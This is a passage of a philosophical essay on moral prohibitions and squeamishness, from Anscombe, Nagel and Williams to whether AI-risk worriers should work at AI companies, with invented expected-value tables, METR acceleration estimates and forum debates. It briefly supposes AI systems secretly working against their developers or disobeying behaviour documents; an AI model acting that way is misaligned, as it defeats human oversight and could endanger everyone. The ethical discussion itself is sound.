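Bennett thought principles are useful because they get people through periods when they are angry or depressed and feel little for anyone else. Huck decided to give up on morality and do whatever came handiest. Bennett would have had him revise his principles instead, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War changed him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Revising them this way requires some sympathy to begin with. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards wrote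 that the saints in heaven would rejoice at the sufferings of the damned, and Bennett suspected that ordinary sympathy had played little part in Edwards's life.

But Bennett defended sympathy, not distaste for an action. Huck sympathised with a man who wanted to go free, whereas sympathy for the people at risk may count in favour of Jim shooting and George taking the job. A defence of their refusals will probably need another argument.

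### Leaving some acts out of the calculation

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe, then at Oxford, complained that English moral philosophers since Sidgwick had all left it open whether a court might sometimes be right to punish an innocent man. She included Ross, who weighed duties against each other, as well as the utilitarians. If someone really thought, before any emergency had arisen, that we should not rule out having an innocent person executed, Anscombe did not want to argue with him, because she thought he had a "corrupt mind". *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* treats this as a reason for excluding such people from philosophical discussion, but her main point was that people should leave the act out of their deliberations.

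She did not say this about every kind of injustice. Taking a man's machine without asking is normally unjust, but it may not be if you need to blow it up to divert a flood. But McCloskey's sheriff is considering the sort of act she had in mind. Smart agonised over that case before he accepted the utilitarian conclusion, and by Anscombe's standards he was already wrong to treat it as a hard question.

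Refusing to argue won't persuade anyone who disagrees. In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) tried to explain what is wrong with considering such acts. He wrote during the Vietnam War and drew on Anscombe's protest against Oxford giving an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. Many people feel that something has gone wrong as soon as certain measures come up for discussion. Nagel agreed that "the fundamental mistake is made there", rather than later, when someone decides that the benefits outweigh the harms.

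One of his reasons was practical. Once officials treat a massacre as a serious option, they can always ease their consciences with some speculation about future peace or prosperity. A utilitarian could accept this reason, and Hare would have, since he wanted police officers to find torture unthinkable. Nagel's other reason, which is harder for a utilitarian to accept, was that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. If a soldier is shooting at you, that is a reason to shoot at him. A child in his village is doing you no harm, and the usefulness of her death to others is not the right kind of fact to justify killing her.

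Nagel called this view absolutism. Absolutists still try to do as much good as they can, but only by means they have not ruled out. They must never commit murder, but they are not required to do whatever it takes to prevent it. If their aim were to prevent as many murders as possible, they could justify committing one to prevent several others.

Nagel also answered the complaint that absolutists care more about their own moral purity than about other people's lives. Murder can make someone impure only if there is already something wrong with it, so a wish to stay pure can't be the basic reason against it. He added that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity for a good cause, because if the act were justified, he would not lose his integrity by doing it. These arguments defend absolutism against the charge of self-indulgence, though a particular absolutist may still be vain.

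Stuart Hampshire, another Oxford philosopher, gave a different defence in *Morality and pessimism* (1972), a lecture that The New York Review of Books printed the following year. He observed that people distinguish between what they ought not to do and what they cannot do. A woman who says "I can't leave him now" means more than that she should stay. Hampshire thought every morality has barriers of this kind, especially around killing, sex, family duties and justice.

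Hampshire expected a utilitarian to reply that the shock people feel when someone crosses a moral barrier is a primitive reaction, and that after reflection its strength should match the harm they expect. He answered that people can think carefully about a barrier and still keep it. They can explain that the act would be cruel or treacherous, and that it would destroy a way of life they admire. He accepted that such prohibitions are human inventions with biological and social functions. But he thought people could value them for other reasons, just as they can prefer a code of manners for reasons unrelated to its function.

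Hampshire also blamed the habit of calculation for a new callousness in politics, and said that governments had "coolly justified" wars and massacres by their long-term benefits. This is weaker evidence against utilitarianism, because he admitted that many of the calculations had proved wrong. Smart had said much the same about tyrants who killed for the sake of a future Utopia.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) discussed David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agreed that this preference involves no logical mistake, but said that anyone who had it would be crazy. He thought that a rational person is unable to make certain choices, which he called unthinkable. If a man deliberates carefully about whether to destroy the world to save his finger and decides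 against it, he has reached the right answer, but his having to deliberate shows that something is wrong with him.

The example supports Anscombe's idea that taking a question seriously can be a fault. It gives less support to people who refuse to do useful harm, because a utilitarian would be equally appalled by the man with the finger. Frankfurt also thought that these limits depend only on what people cannot help caring about. Someone who cares above all about saving lives might find it unthinkable to walk away from the captives.

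### Two ways of saying "I cannot"

Frankfurt says that a person may believe he is required to do something and then find that he can't go through with it. "I can't" then sounds like an admission of weakness, but Williams thought it could also express a moral judgment. In *Moral incapacity* (1995), he examined what we mean when we say, usually as praise, that someone was not capable of acting in a certain way.

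Roman Altshuler explains the distinction between psychological and moral incapacity in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013). A person takes a psychological incapacity into account when deciding what to do, as they would a bad knee, whereas a moral incapacity is the conclusion they reach.

Suppose the sheriff asks two deputies to sign a false statement against the innocent man. The first thinks he ought to sign but knows his hand will shake too much, so he looks for a rubber stamp to use instead. The second thinks about the riots, the man in the cell and what a deputy's job is, and says she can't do it. She means that she won't try to sign, not that she would fail if she did.

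She isn't just picking an option either, as she might pick a dessert. Williams thought that by deliberating, people discover their moral incapacities, which are the things they are unable to do given what they care about. They can't get rid of these incapacities at will, because something a person could lose at will wouldn't be an incapacity.

Altshuler describes an awkward case from another philosopher, Taylor. A revolutionary decides, after deliberating, to kill someone who has betrayed his group, but finds that he cannot pull the trigger. He has not concluded that he can't do it, because all his deliberation favoured shooting. On Williams's account, this can still be a moral incapacity if the revolutionary could have reached that conclusion by reasoning from what he cares about. This makes it hard to tell whether Huck was merely weak. If he had thought about friendship, he might have concluded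 that he couldn't betray the runaway, or he might have repeated what people in Missouri had taught him.

Other philosophers have revised Williams's account of moral incapacity. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* asks whether Martin Luther was describing a moral incapacity when he said that he could do no other. It defends Williams's use of possible deliberation but finds that his account needs additions to cover morally unthinkable acts. *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity* argues that these incapacities come from reason itself. If so, other people can criticise them like any other piece of reasoning.

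So if Jim says that he can't shoot, the squeamishness charge fits only if he is reporting a weakness. But a moral incapacity may still rest on bad reasons. Williams said that being incapable of something can be a virtue or a failing, such as "a kind of feebleness". Altshuler points out that a man who is committed to making others suffer for his own pleasure may be unwilling to obey a rule against it, but that his unwillingness is no objection to the rule.

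### Bigots, and the price of not looking

Bigots also have moral barriers. Huck was shocked at the idea of stealing children from their owner, and his neighbours would presumably have found it unthinkable for a decent person to help a slave escape. Hampshire lists sexual customs beside killing among the areas where we should expect barriers, and many people have regarded a harmless marriage as an outrage. *Two Secular Critics of Humanist Ethics*, a lecture that discusses Hampshire, adds that people can't choose individually about matters such as property and criminal justice. Hampshire's view therefore presupposes much more moral agreement than many liberals want.

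Hampshire could reply that reviewing a barrier is different from deciding whether to cross it. He expected reasonable people to review their prohibitions and reject some. Bennett's check would help, because sympathy for the couple counts against a ban on their marriage, while sympathy for the man in the cell supports the ban on framing him. Nagel's principle also separates the two cases, since the sheriff would be attacking a man who has done nothing to justify it, but the couple aren't attacking anyone. If Anscombe's remark rules out even this review, it goes too far, because people who never ask why something is unthinkable won't find out when they are wrong. Nagel later wrote in *Types of Intuition*, published in the London Review of Books, that some explanations of our strongest moral intuitions would, if correct, undermine their authority.

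Refusing to weigh can also lead to more deaths. The person in the earlier example, who meets 10,000 cases, correctly spots 95 real exceptions to a rule and mistakes 495 ordinary cases for exceptions. If acting on each real exception saves nineteen lives on balance, as accepting the captain's offer would, and each mistake kills one person for nothing, then acting on her calculations saves 1,805 lives and kills 495 people. Refusing to calculate would therefore result in 1,310 more deaths. If each mistake killed four people, she would do better not to calculate. An absolutist will say that this comparison misses the point, because she would be murdering the people killed by mistake. But he still has to accept that many more people may die if she follows his advice.

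Nagel accepted that it might become impossible to hold to absolutism when the case for breaking a prohibition was "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". This is hard to reconcile with his objection to considering such acts at all, since nobody can tell that a case is overwhelming without looking at the consequences. Perhaps people can refuse to search for exceptions and still notice an enormous one, as a juror who avoids the newspapers during a trial will still notice if war breaks out. Nagel did not say how much had to be at stake. In a real case, nobody could be extremely certain of the captain's word.

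Nagel also did not think this exception would resolve every dilemma. Someone who keeps a prohibition despite terrible consequences may feel that his reasons were not good enough, and so may someone who breaks it. Nagel suggested that the two kinds of moral thinking might not form one coherent system, and that circumstances might leave a person with "no course free of guilt and responsibility for evil".

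People can get into a position where every choice is wrong through their own fault, for example by becoming engaged to two people at once. Nagel saw no contradiction in supposing that this could also happen to an innocent person, though we would then have to give up the principle that people can always do what they ought to do. If Jim is in such a position, neither refusing nor shooting will keep his hands clean.

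An act-utilitarian will reply that one of the available acts must be at least as good as the others, and that doing it is not wrong. Hampshire rejected the thought behind this reply. According to a review of his essays in The New York Review of Books, his main target was the idea that we can always find a choice "that leaves us nothing to regret".

### Regret without a mistake

People can have much to regret without having done anything wrong. In *Moral Luck* (1976), Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident will be sorry it happened, but the driver will also feel what Williams called agent-regret, which the others can't feel because they didn't do it. Other people will rightly tell the driver he is not to blame, but they may have doubts about him if he agrees too readily. He may want to do something for the child's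 family, even though he knows he can't make up for what happened.

People can also feel agent-regret about something they did deliberately and for a good reason. Suppose Maren, a ship's engineer, shuts a watertight door on three trapped sailors because the ship would otherwise sink with ninety other people on board. Years later she still writes to the three families. Telling her that the ship would have sunk doesn't help, because she has never doubted it. If she learned that she could safely have waited another minute, she would also be distressed at having made a mistake. If she learned that the compartment had been empty, most of her regret would disappear. She is distressed because she killed three people, and this is true whether or not she was right to shut the door.

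Agent-regret is therefore not evidence of a wrong choice. If Jim shoots a captive, he will probably have nightmares about the man whether or not the shooting was justified, so he can't use them to judge whether it was. People can easily make the same mistake before acting. Someone who says "I could never live with myself" may be right about how he would feel and still be wrong to refuse.

Agent-regret does not show that a choice was right either, or that the person who made it is decent. Himmler's men suffered too, but by Arendt's account they had learned to pity themselves, whereas Maren thinks about the sailors and their families. A utilitarian who called her regret irrational would be mistaking it for a belief that she should have left the door open, which she has never held.

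## The expected-value case for helping to build dangerous AI

Smart thought that utilitarians could usually ignore the distant future, because the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. In his half of Smart and Williams, he imagined a man deciding whether to seduce his neighbour's wife. One of their remote descendants might greatly benefit humanity, but a descendant who does great harm is just as likely. The man can therefore ignore both possibilities and consider the unhappiness he would cause now.

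Smart made an exception for human extinction. A statesman contemplating nuclear war would have to consider effects perhaps millions of years ahead if there was some chance, "even a small one", that the war would destroy the human race. He then listed new technologies that might pose equally dramatic problems, including a machine more intelligent than any human, which could design a still more intelligent machine, and so on. He took this idea from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good.

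Smart was interested in whether we should care about such a machine's happiness as much as our own, if it was conscious, and did not discuss whether it might kill everyone. But what he said about nuclear war applies to any technology that might end human history. He thought it "temporally parochial" to care less about future generations than about present ones.

Some people who think that AI might cause extinction have taken jobs at the companies building it. They give reasons that a utilitarian could accept, even though a utilitarian who agreed with them about the risk would seem to have an overwhelming reason not to help build it.

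### "Someone is going to build it"

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI may be catastrophic.
2. Other people will build it whether or not this person helps.
3. A careful person who takes part lowers the risk by more than she raises it.
4. So taking part has a higher expected value than staying out.

George's older colleague argued in much the same way for the post in the weapons laboratory.

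The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a careful version of the argument when he joined Anthropic, a leading AI company and the maker of the Claude models, in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of AI. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic might be responsible. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The most promising plan he could work out depends on luck or on weaker AIs solving the problem in a hurry, and those AIs might be faulty or secretly working against us.

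Carlsmith doesn't think that medical cures and economic growth justify taking this risk now. He suspects that even someone who cared only about people alive today should prefer to wait at least a few years. The only possible justification he has left for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will build it otherwise. He would like governments and companies to stop everyone from building it until they understand how to do so safely. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, much less that people worried about safety should refuse to work there.

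He thinks a leading company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying its most advanced models, publishing evidence of danger, setting standards for its competitors and supporting regulation. He is wary of any version of this argument that requires Anthropic to cripple its own business. His job is to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and he admits that this may not address the main danger. If the worst risk comes from AIs that disobey such documents, a better document will make little difference.

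Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and also joined Anthropic in 2025, gave similar reasons that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and require strong evidence of safety before continuing. But he said too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them.

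People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to go slowly but each company speeds up for fear of losing. Karnofsky thinks that if this were right, joining the race would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong, because the world would be better if everyone who thought like you refrained. According to a summary by Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Karnofsky instead compares his situation to being in the wilderness with tigers that are trying to kill you, where fighting back doesn't betray the tigers. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries left the field, progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown, but he thinks losing those people would do more harm than the slowdown would do good.

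Karnofsky hopes that careful companies will develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy. He draws on his experience funding campaigns for farm animals, which found it much easier to get companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs than to get governments to pass laws, because the change cost the companies little and protests embarrassed them. Cheap measures may not be enough to make AI safe, though, and Karnofsky says reaching a really low level of risk will require government policy.

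### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an engineer called Nadia can join an AI company's safety team. She estimates that her safety work would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points. It would also make the company's models more useful and speed up the race, which she thinks would add 0.001 points. With eight billion people alive, each thousandth of a percentage point equals 80,000 expected lives.

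| | Her estimate | If she would speed up the race three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by her safety work | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Lives lost through acceleration | 80,000 | 240,000 |
| Net effect | 80,000 saved | 80,000 lost |

The figures are invented, and nobody could measure changes this small. If Nadia has underestimated her effect on the race by more than a factor of two, joining does more harm than good. If she thinks both columns are equally likely to be right, the expected value of joining is zero.

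Counting future generations doesn't help Nadia decide between the columns, because it multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. It matters more when she compares extinction with the good that AI might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI could prevent ten million deaths a year, getting it one day sooner would save about 27,000 people. If only living people count, that would offset about a third of her loss in the second column. But extinction, unlike a day's delay, would also prevent every later generation from existing, so someone who shares Smart's view of the future will give the delay much less weight.

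Nadia has also left out what will happen if she says no. Suppose the company would then hire another engineer, who would speed up the race just as much but remove only 0.0015 points of risk through safety work.

| | If Nadia takes the job | If the other engineer takes it | Difference Nadia makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate of acceleration | 80,000 saved | 40,000 saved | 40,000 saved |
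| Three times the acceleration | 80,000 lost | 120,000 lost | 40,000 saved |

Nadia now does some good by joining in either case, because the acceleration will happen without her. This is why the second premise matters so much to the argument. That premise also makes her contribution smaller, since much of her safety work would happen without her too.

The result still depends on her being no better than her replacement at making the models more capable. If she would speed up the race by 20% more than the other engineer, she still saves 24,000 lives on the original estimate, but there is a net loss of 8,000 lives if the acceleration is three times as great. The company may also have room for both of them, in which case she replaces nobody, or the other engineer may go to work for a competitor.

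Even a positive total wouldn't show that an act-utilitarian ought to take the job. She should compare the job with her best alternative, which might be testing AI models for an independent organisation or helping a government write rules for them. If the alternative would save 50,000 lives in expectation and the job would save 40,000, she should turn the job down.

### Does safety work at these companies make things safer?

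Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a leading AI company, and he always tells them no. He mainly disputes the third premise. Much of the work companies do on safety also improves their products, and he thinks they will favour research that does. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers was a way to control the chatbots, but it was also a breakthrough in making them marketable. When researchers test a model for dangerous abilities, their colleagues may then try to raise its score.

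Rogero also doubts that someone like Nadia could change the company's direction. She would have to gain influence there without adopting its outlook, push it to act against its financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to matter. If she plans to stay quiet until something goes badly wrong and then warn the public, she may not be senior enough to find out about it. She will probably get only one chance, and evidence that seems conclusive to her may not convince anyone outside.

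Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) adds that safety teams make an AI company look responsible, which helps it to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. In the discussion, a staff member at a careers organisation that lists jobs at such companies disagreed, saying that these jobs, even outside safety teams, could be the best step for some people. Another reader argued that if safety-minded people refuse the jobs, less skilled and less concerned people will take them. Because members of an organisation tend to adopt each other's beliefs, the whole company would then take the danger less seriously.

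Ellen replied that considering each person's choice separately can be misleading. If the community worried about AI stopped recommending these jobs, the public would learn that the community no longer trusted the companies, and the community might start trying to restrict the companies' work. An act-utilitarian can accept this and still point out that Nadia decides only for herself, so she should ask what other people will actually do, as Smart would have told her. But Ellen's argument has more force against the careers organisation, whose recommendations affect many people.

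Karnofsky took such a job, but he is far from confident that the work does good. He says research on making AIs do what we want could backfire by drawing people away from a better approach, persuading the public that the problem is solved, or helping a malicious group control its AIs. He adds that a safety researcher might do net harm just by annoying the wrong person. When asked whether such work was more like 60% or 51% likely to do good, he said he thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49 for the very long run.

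Suppose a project has a 51% chance of saving a million lives and a 49% chance of causing a million deaths. Its expected value is 20,000 lives saved, but if the true odds are 49 to 51, it is 20,000 lives lost. Smart ignored the remote effects of seducing a neighbour's wife because they roughly cancelled out. The effects of AI safety work may almost cancel out too. If they do, the case for doing it depends on a small difference that is very hard to estimate.

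In the interview, Karnofsky agreed that the odds improve when many people work on different projects. If 10,000 projects each had a 51% chance of doing good, with effects of equal size and independent outcomes, together they would have about a 98% chance of doing more good than harm. But if they all relied on the same mistaken idea about how AI will develop, they could all do harm.

Nadia may also want the answer to be yes. Smart's unhappy husband was likely to exaggerate the case for divorce, and a large salary could affect her estimates in the same way. Karnofsky points out that he is married to Anthropic's president and isn't a neutral party. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in the company for now, partly so he could give money away, but he recognises that they might distort his judgment. These interests don't show that either man is wrong, but they are a reason to check the calculation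 with someone who has nothing to gain from the result, especially when a difference of two percentage points would reverse it.

### How fast the companies are moving

Nadia can't judge what it would mean to speed up the race without knowing how fast it is already going. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company and concluded that its models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

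The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure, an index of benchmark scores, was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of about 1.3 or 3. The higher figure is more than twice the lower, and an error that large would be enough to turn Nadia's original estimate from a gain into a loss.

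METR did not measure how much one engineer speeds up a company, let alone how much one adds to the risk of extinction. It did guess that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. If AI does more of the work, an extra human may speed up the race less. But if Nadia improves the AI that does the research, she may speed up everything it does afterwards. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

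A faster race also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose a dangerous model is four years away at the old pace, and learning to control it will take three. If the pace doubles and safety research doesn't speed up, the model will arrive a year before anyone knows how to control it. A small further acceleration could do little harm or a great deal, depending on how close safety researchers are to finishing. Nadia's calculation assumes that each bit of extra speed adds the same amount of risk, which may be wrong.

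Even people inside the company may find it hard to estimate the pace. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

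Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but the redaction leaves Nadia to decide whether to join without seeing the evidence she most needs.

### Would the others really carry on?

In 2025 Karnofsky predicted that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted. Carlsmith similarly argued that some developers would go ahead whatever anyone else did. By September 2026 there was some evidence that a slowdown might attract more support than this suggests. In his essay that month, Amodei said that companies had to make their models more capable at a slower pace, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, both responded favourably.

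They risk little by saying so. Karpf is sceptical of letting AI companies regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The three executives also can't carry out the plan by themselves. Choe (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that Anthropic had begun one part of it alone, but that the rest would require cooperation across the industry and between governments, including authoritarian ones.

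The second premise treats what other developers will do as a fact that Nadia can only adapt to. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the companies could choose to stop, or other people could stop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He says this partly to explain why he went into the field, but it applies equally to a decision to slow down.

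Suppose that an industry-wide slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points, saving 400 million lives in expectation. The 80,000 lives in Nadia's first estimate are one five-thousandth of that. If her joining makes the slowdown even 0.02 percentage points less likely, perhaps by helping the company look responsible, it cancels all the good she expected to do. It would double that good if it made the slowdown more likely by the same amount, perhaps because she found evidence of danger that persuaded a government.

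Most engineers probably affect the industry much less than this, but a few may not. Choe describes two resignations in the week before Amodei called for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon said Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and Anthony Aguirre, the head of an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said this had lit a fire under the industry. Joe Benton then left a safety team at Anthropic. He said many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would replace them, and if they continued, they might take part in enormous harm. These departures are some evidence that people can influence the race by refusing to take part in it. They are weaker evidence that Nadia should turn the job down, since the public paid attention to Coxon and Benton partly because they had worked in the industry.

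## Whether refusing to build dangerous AI is squeamish

Suppose Nadia turns the job down. She accepts that the safety team might do slightly more good with her than without, but she won't help a company build something she thinks could kill everyone. People in her position seldom hear the word "squeamish", but critics inside the AI safety community make much the same complaint in other words.

In a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explains his new job, Carlsmith wrote that parts of this community had been "overly purist/deontological/fastidious" about safety work that might also make AI more capable. He called this a separate discussion and thought there were arguments on both sides. He was criticising people who avoid useful research because of a side effect. He responds much more fully to people who object to working at AI companies.

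An OpenAI researcher had made a sharper complaint during an earlier debate about whether to pause AI. The researcher feared that the safety movement would become like the environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, and mentioned people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt they would be contributing to the problem. One reader admitted to hesitating for this reason, and defended climate activists who give up flying to live with integrity. The researcher answered that "integrity" here was a kinder name for virtue signalling, which is the accusation of self-indulgence in newer terms.

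The reader replied that the activists rarely mentioned what they had given up unless someone asked, which makes giving it up a poor signal. An act-utilitarian has a simpler objection, that one subscription adds almost nothing to the race, so a safety researcher who would work better with the product should buy it. The reader agreed about researchers but was defending everyone else.

Carlsmith has faced the opposite accusation. One commenter thought his post read like a full justification for refusing the job, and that he was straining to defend something he knew deep down was wrong. Another reader suggested that Carlsmith just weighed the considerations differently. Williams had warned that it is hard to tell what motivates someone else, and the accusers on both sides had little evidence of motive.

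### The less brutal guard

People who refuse such work sometimes say there is a "deontological bar" against it, meaning a prohibition that holds even when breaking it seems to have better results. In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out what these bars are.

His clearest example is the assassination of an elected leader. A bad leader's policies may kill thousands, but someone who plans to kill him for that reason is probably wrong about what would follow. Even a brilliant forecaster should hold back, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, and those who are mistaken would also act on any exception made for the real ones.

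Alexander then describes two groups in AI safety, each worried that the other is violating a moral prohibition. One wants to help the least irresponsible companies win the race, and the other wants to pause or ban the research. He mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off, yet many people feel that nobody should take the job.

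The worry about the second group is that a mass movement needs allies its members may dislike and slogans they may find stupid, and has limited control over who turns up, including people who may be violent.

Alexander looks for a general test to judge the two groups. He starts with the rule that we should act only as we could want everyone to act. This forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would have no wars. He then tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let Alexander exaggerate the merits of a good charity on his blog, because plenty of people already spread mild misinformation online. His best version forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm has broken down so badly that those who keep it lose to those who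 don't. Ukraine can keep its army under this rule because it would lose a war without one, but Alexander can't exaggerate, because honesty would lose him at most some readers.

He finds that this test does not currently rule out working with AI companies. They have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so any norm against supporting them has already failed. He finds that the test doesn't rule out the activists' work either, since no functioning norm forbids mass politics. But he notices that his reasoning about the companies would also permit someone to take the guard's job.

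A test that allows someone to work as a guard probably misses what is wrong with the job. Alexander treats bars as agreements among people who can't trust each other's forecasts, but a guard wrongs the prisoners he beats regardless of what other guards do. Nagel's principle covers this case because the prisoners have done nothing to justify the beatings. It applies less easily to an AI engineer, who attacks nobody but exposes people to a danger she hopes to avoid. Drivers also expose pedestrians to danger, so anyone who wants a bar against the engineer's work has to say why this risk is different, perhaps because it is so large and because nobody asked the people who bear it.

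Activists who commented on Astral Codex Ten also rejected the comparison between the two groups. They said that keeping violent people out takes little effort once a group has clear rules, and one thought that spending even 5% of an organisation's resources on it would be ridiculous. One also accused people who avoid protests of snobbery and cowardice. This is the squeamishness charge made in the other direction, against people who let their distaste for chanting in the street outweigh the good a protest might do. Other readers replied that large demonstrations do attract embarrassing people, which suggests the distaste has some basis.

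### Whether ignorance lifts the bar

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that there can be no general bar on supporting AI companies. Few people would object to someone joining a company that used AI to help puppies. Any bar must be limited to companies likely to do terrible harm, and on this view it binds only workers who believe they work for one. Similarly, a guest who drops a glass by accident hasn't broken the rule against destroying the host's things, as he would have by smashing it on purpose. If our real complaint about an engineer is that she has underestimated the danger, we should tell her so rather than accuse her of breaking a rule.

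Some readers thought this would ruin the rule. They argued that people most need a prohibition when they are convinced it gives the wrong answer, and that people who agree about little else can coordinate around a short rule such as "thou shalt not kill". The author replied that nobody takes those words literally, since people drive cars knowing they might kill someone, and that people understand the rule to forbid murder, which already involves intention.

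The proposal is awkward for AI because it might bar Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, while allowing an engineer who has never thought about it to do the work. The rule would fill the laboratory with careless people like George's rival.

One way round this is to blame people for not finding out. The idea came up in a discussion of MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). In that piece, Nate Soares complains that people who expect AI to kill everyone hide this from politicians as if it were shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official where the boldest claim other guests would make was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a superintelligence wiping everyone out was a bigger worry.

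Soares was asking people to speak plainly, not to refuse jobs. But one reader wanted them to show more courage by treating those who work in the industry as evil. An Anthropic employee who helped make the company's models more capable disagreed. The employee argued that taking such a job usually breaks no moral rule, because the people who take it don't believe it does the harm that critics expect. Others answered that someone whose employer turns out to be a fraud still owes something to the customers, even if he never suspected the fraud. Several people preferred to call the work evil but not the workers. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that comparisons with Nazis only made conversation less likely.

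The Anthropic employee had clearly thought about the danger, so ignorance is not much of an excuse. The employee believed the work reduced the risk of extinction, but thought there was around a 25% chance that it was a terrible mistake.

### Fifteen per cent against thirty

Another long argument followed a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin addressed Anthropic's staff and appealed to ordinary professional ethics. He wrote that engineers in other fields would not keep releasing a technology if their own colleagues thought it had a double-digit chance of causing human extinction.

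One reader asked him to imagine an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic is the company that builds AI with human-level general abilities, and at 30% if another company does. Helping Anthropic might then seem to halve the risk. But someone pointed out in reply that the comparison holds only if the other companies stop once Anthropic succeeds.

That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose there is one other company, and it goes ahead anyway. Humanity then has to survive both projects. If the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%, compared with 30% if only the careless company builds. On these figures, Anthropic lowers the risk only if, once it succeeds, it has a more than 41% chance of stopping the other company.

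Another critic in Samin's thread thought that no such calculation could justify the work, because people foresee consequences badly and do better by keeping to certain prohibitions even when the calculation favours an exception. Suppose an assassin is about to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. The critic said you should still be prosecuted for murder if you accepted. This is the captain's offer to Jim on a smaller scale, so someone who thinks Jim should shoot may not be persuaded by the example. The critic concluded that building an "extinction machine" is wrong, even for a company slightly more likely than its rivals to pull back in time.

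The critic's opponent agreed that consequences can justify a rule, and asked whether they justified a rule against building dangerous AI. The opponent argued that a ban on murder works because nearly everybody accepts it, but other companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. If you decide not to murder someone, that person will normally live, but people may die of AI no matter who builds it. The opponent compared a careful AI company to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient.

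The critic answered that surgeons have to ask first. Another participant suggested that a company might do something like asking by loudly telling the public how dangerous its work was and campaigning for the government to shut down the whole industry, including the company itself.

Consent is perhaps the most useful point in this exchange, because it distinguishes the AI engineer's case from Jim's. The captives are begging Jim to shoot, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whom AI might kill whether it should be built, and they would certainly disagree with one another. An act-utilitarian can reply that people would want whatever gives them the best chance of survival, whether or not anyone has asked them. But a patient who was operated on without consent might still complain, even if the surgeon was right about the odds.

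### Those who left and those who stayed

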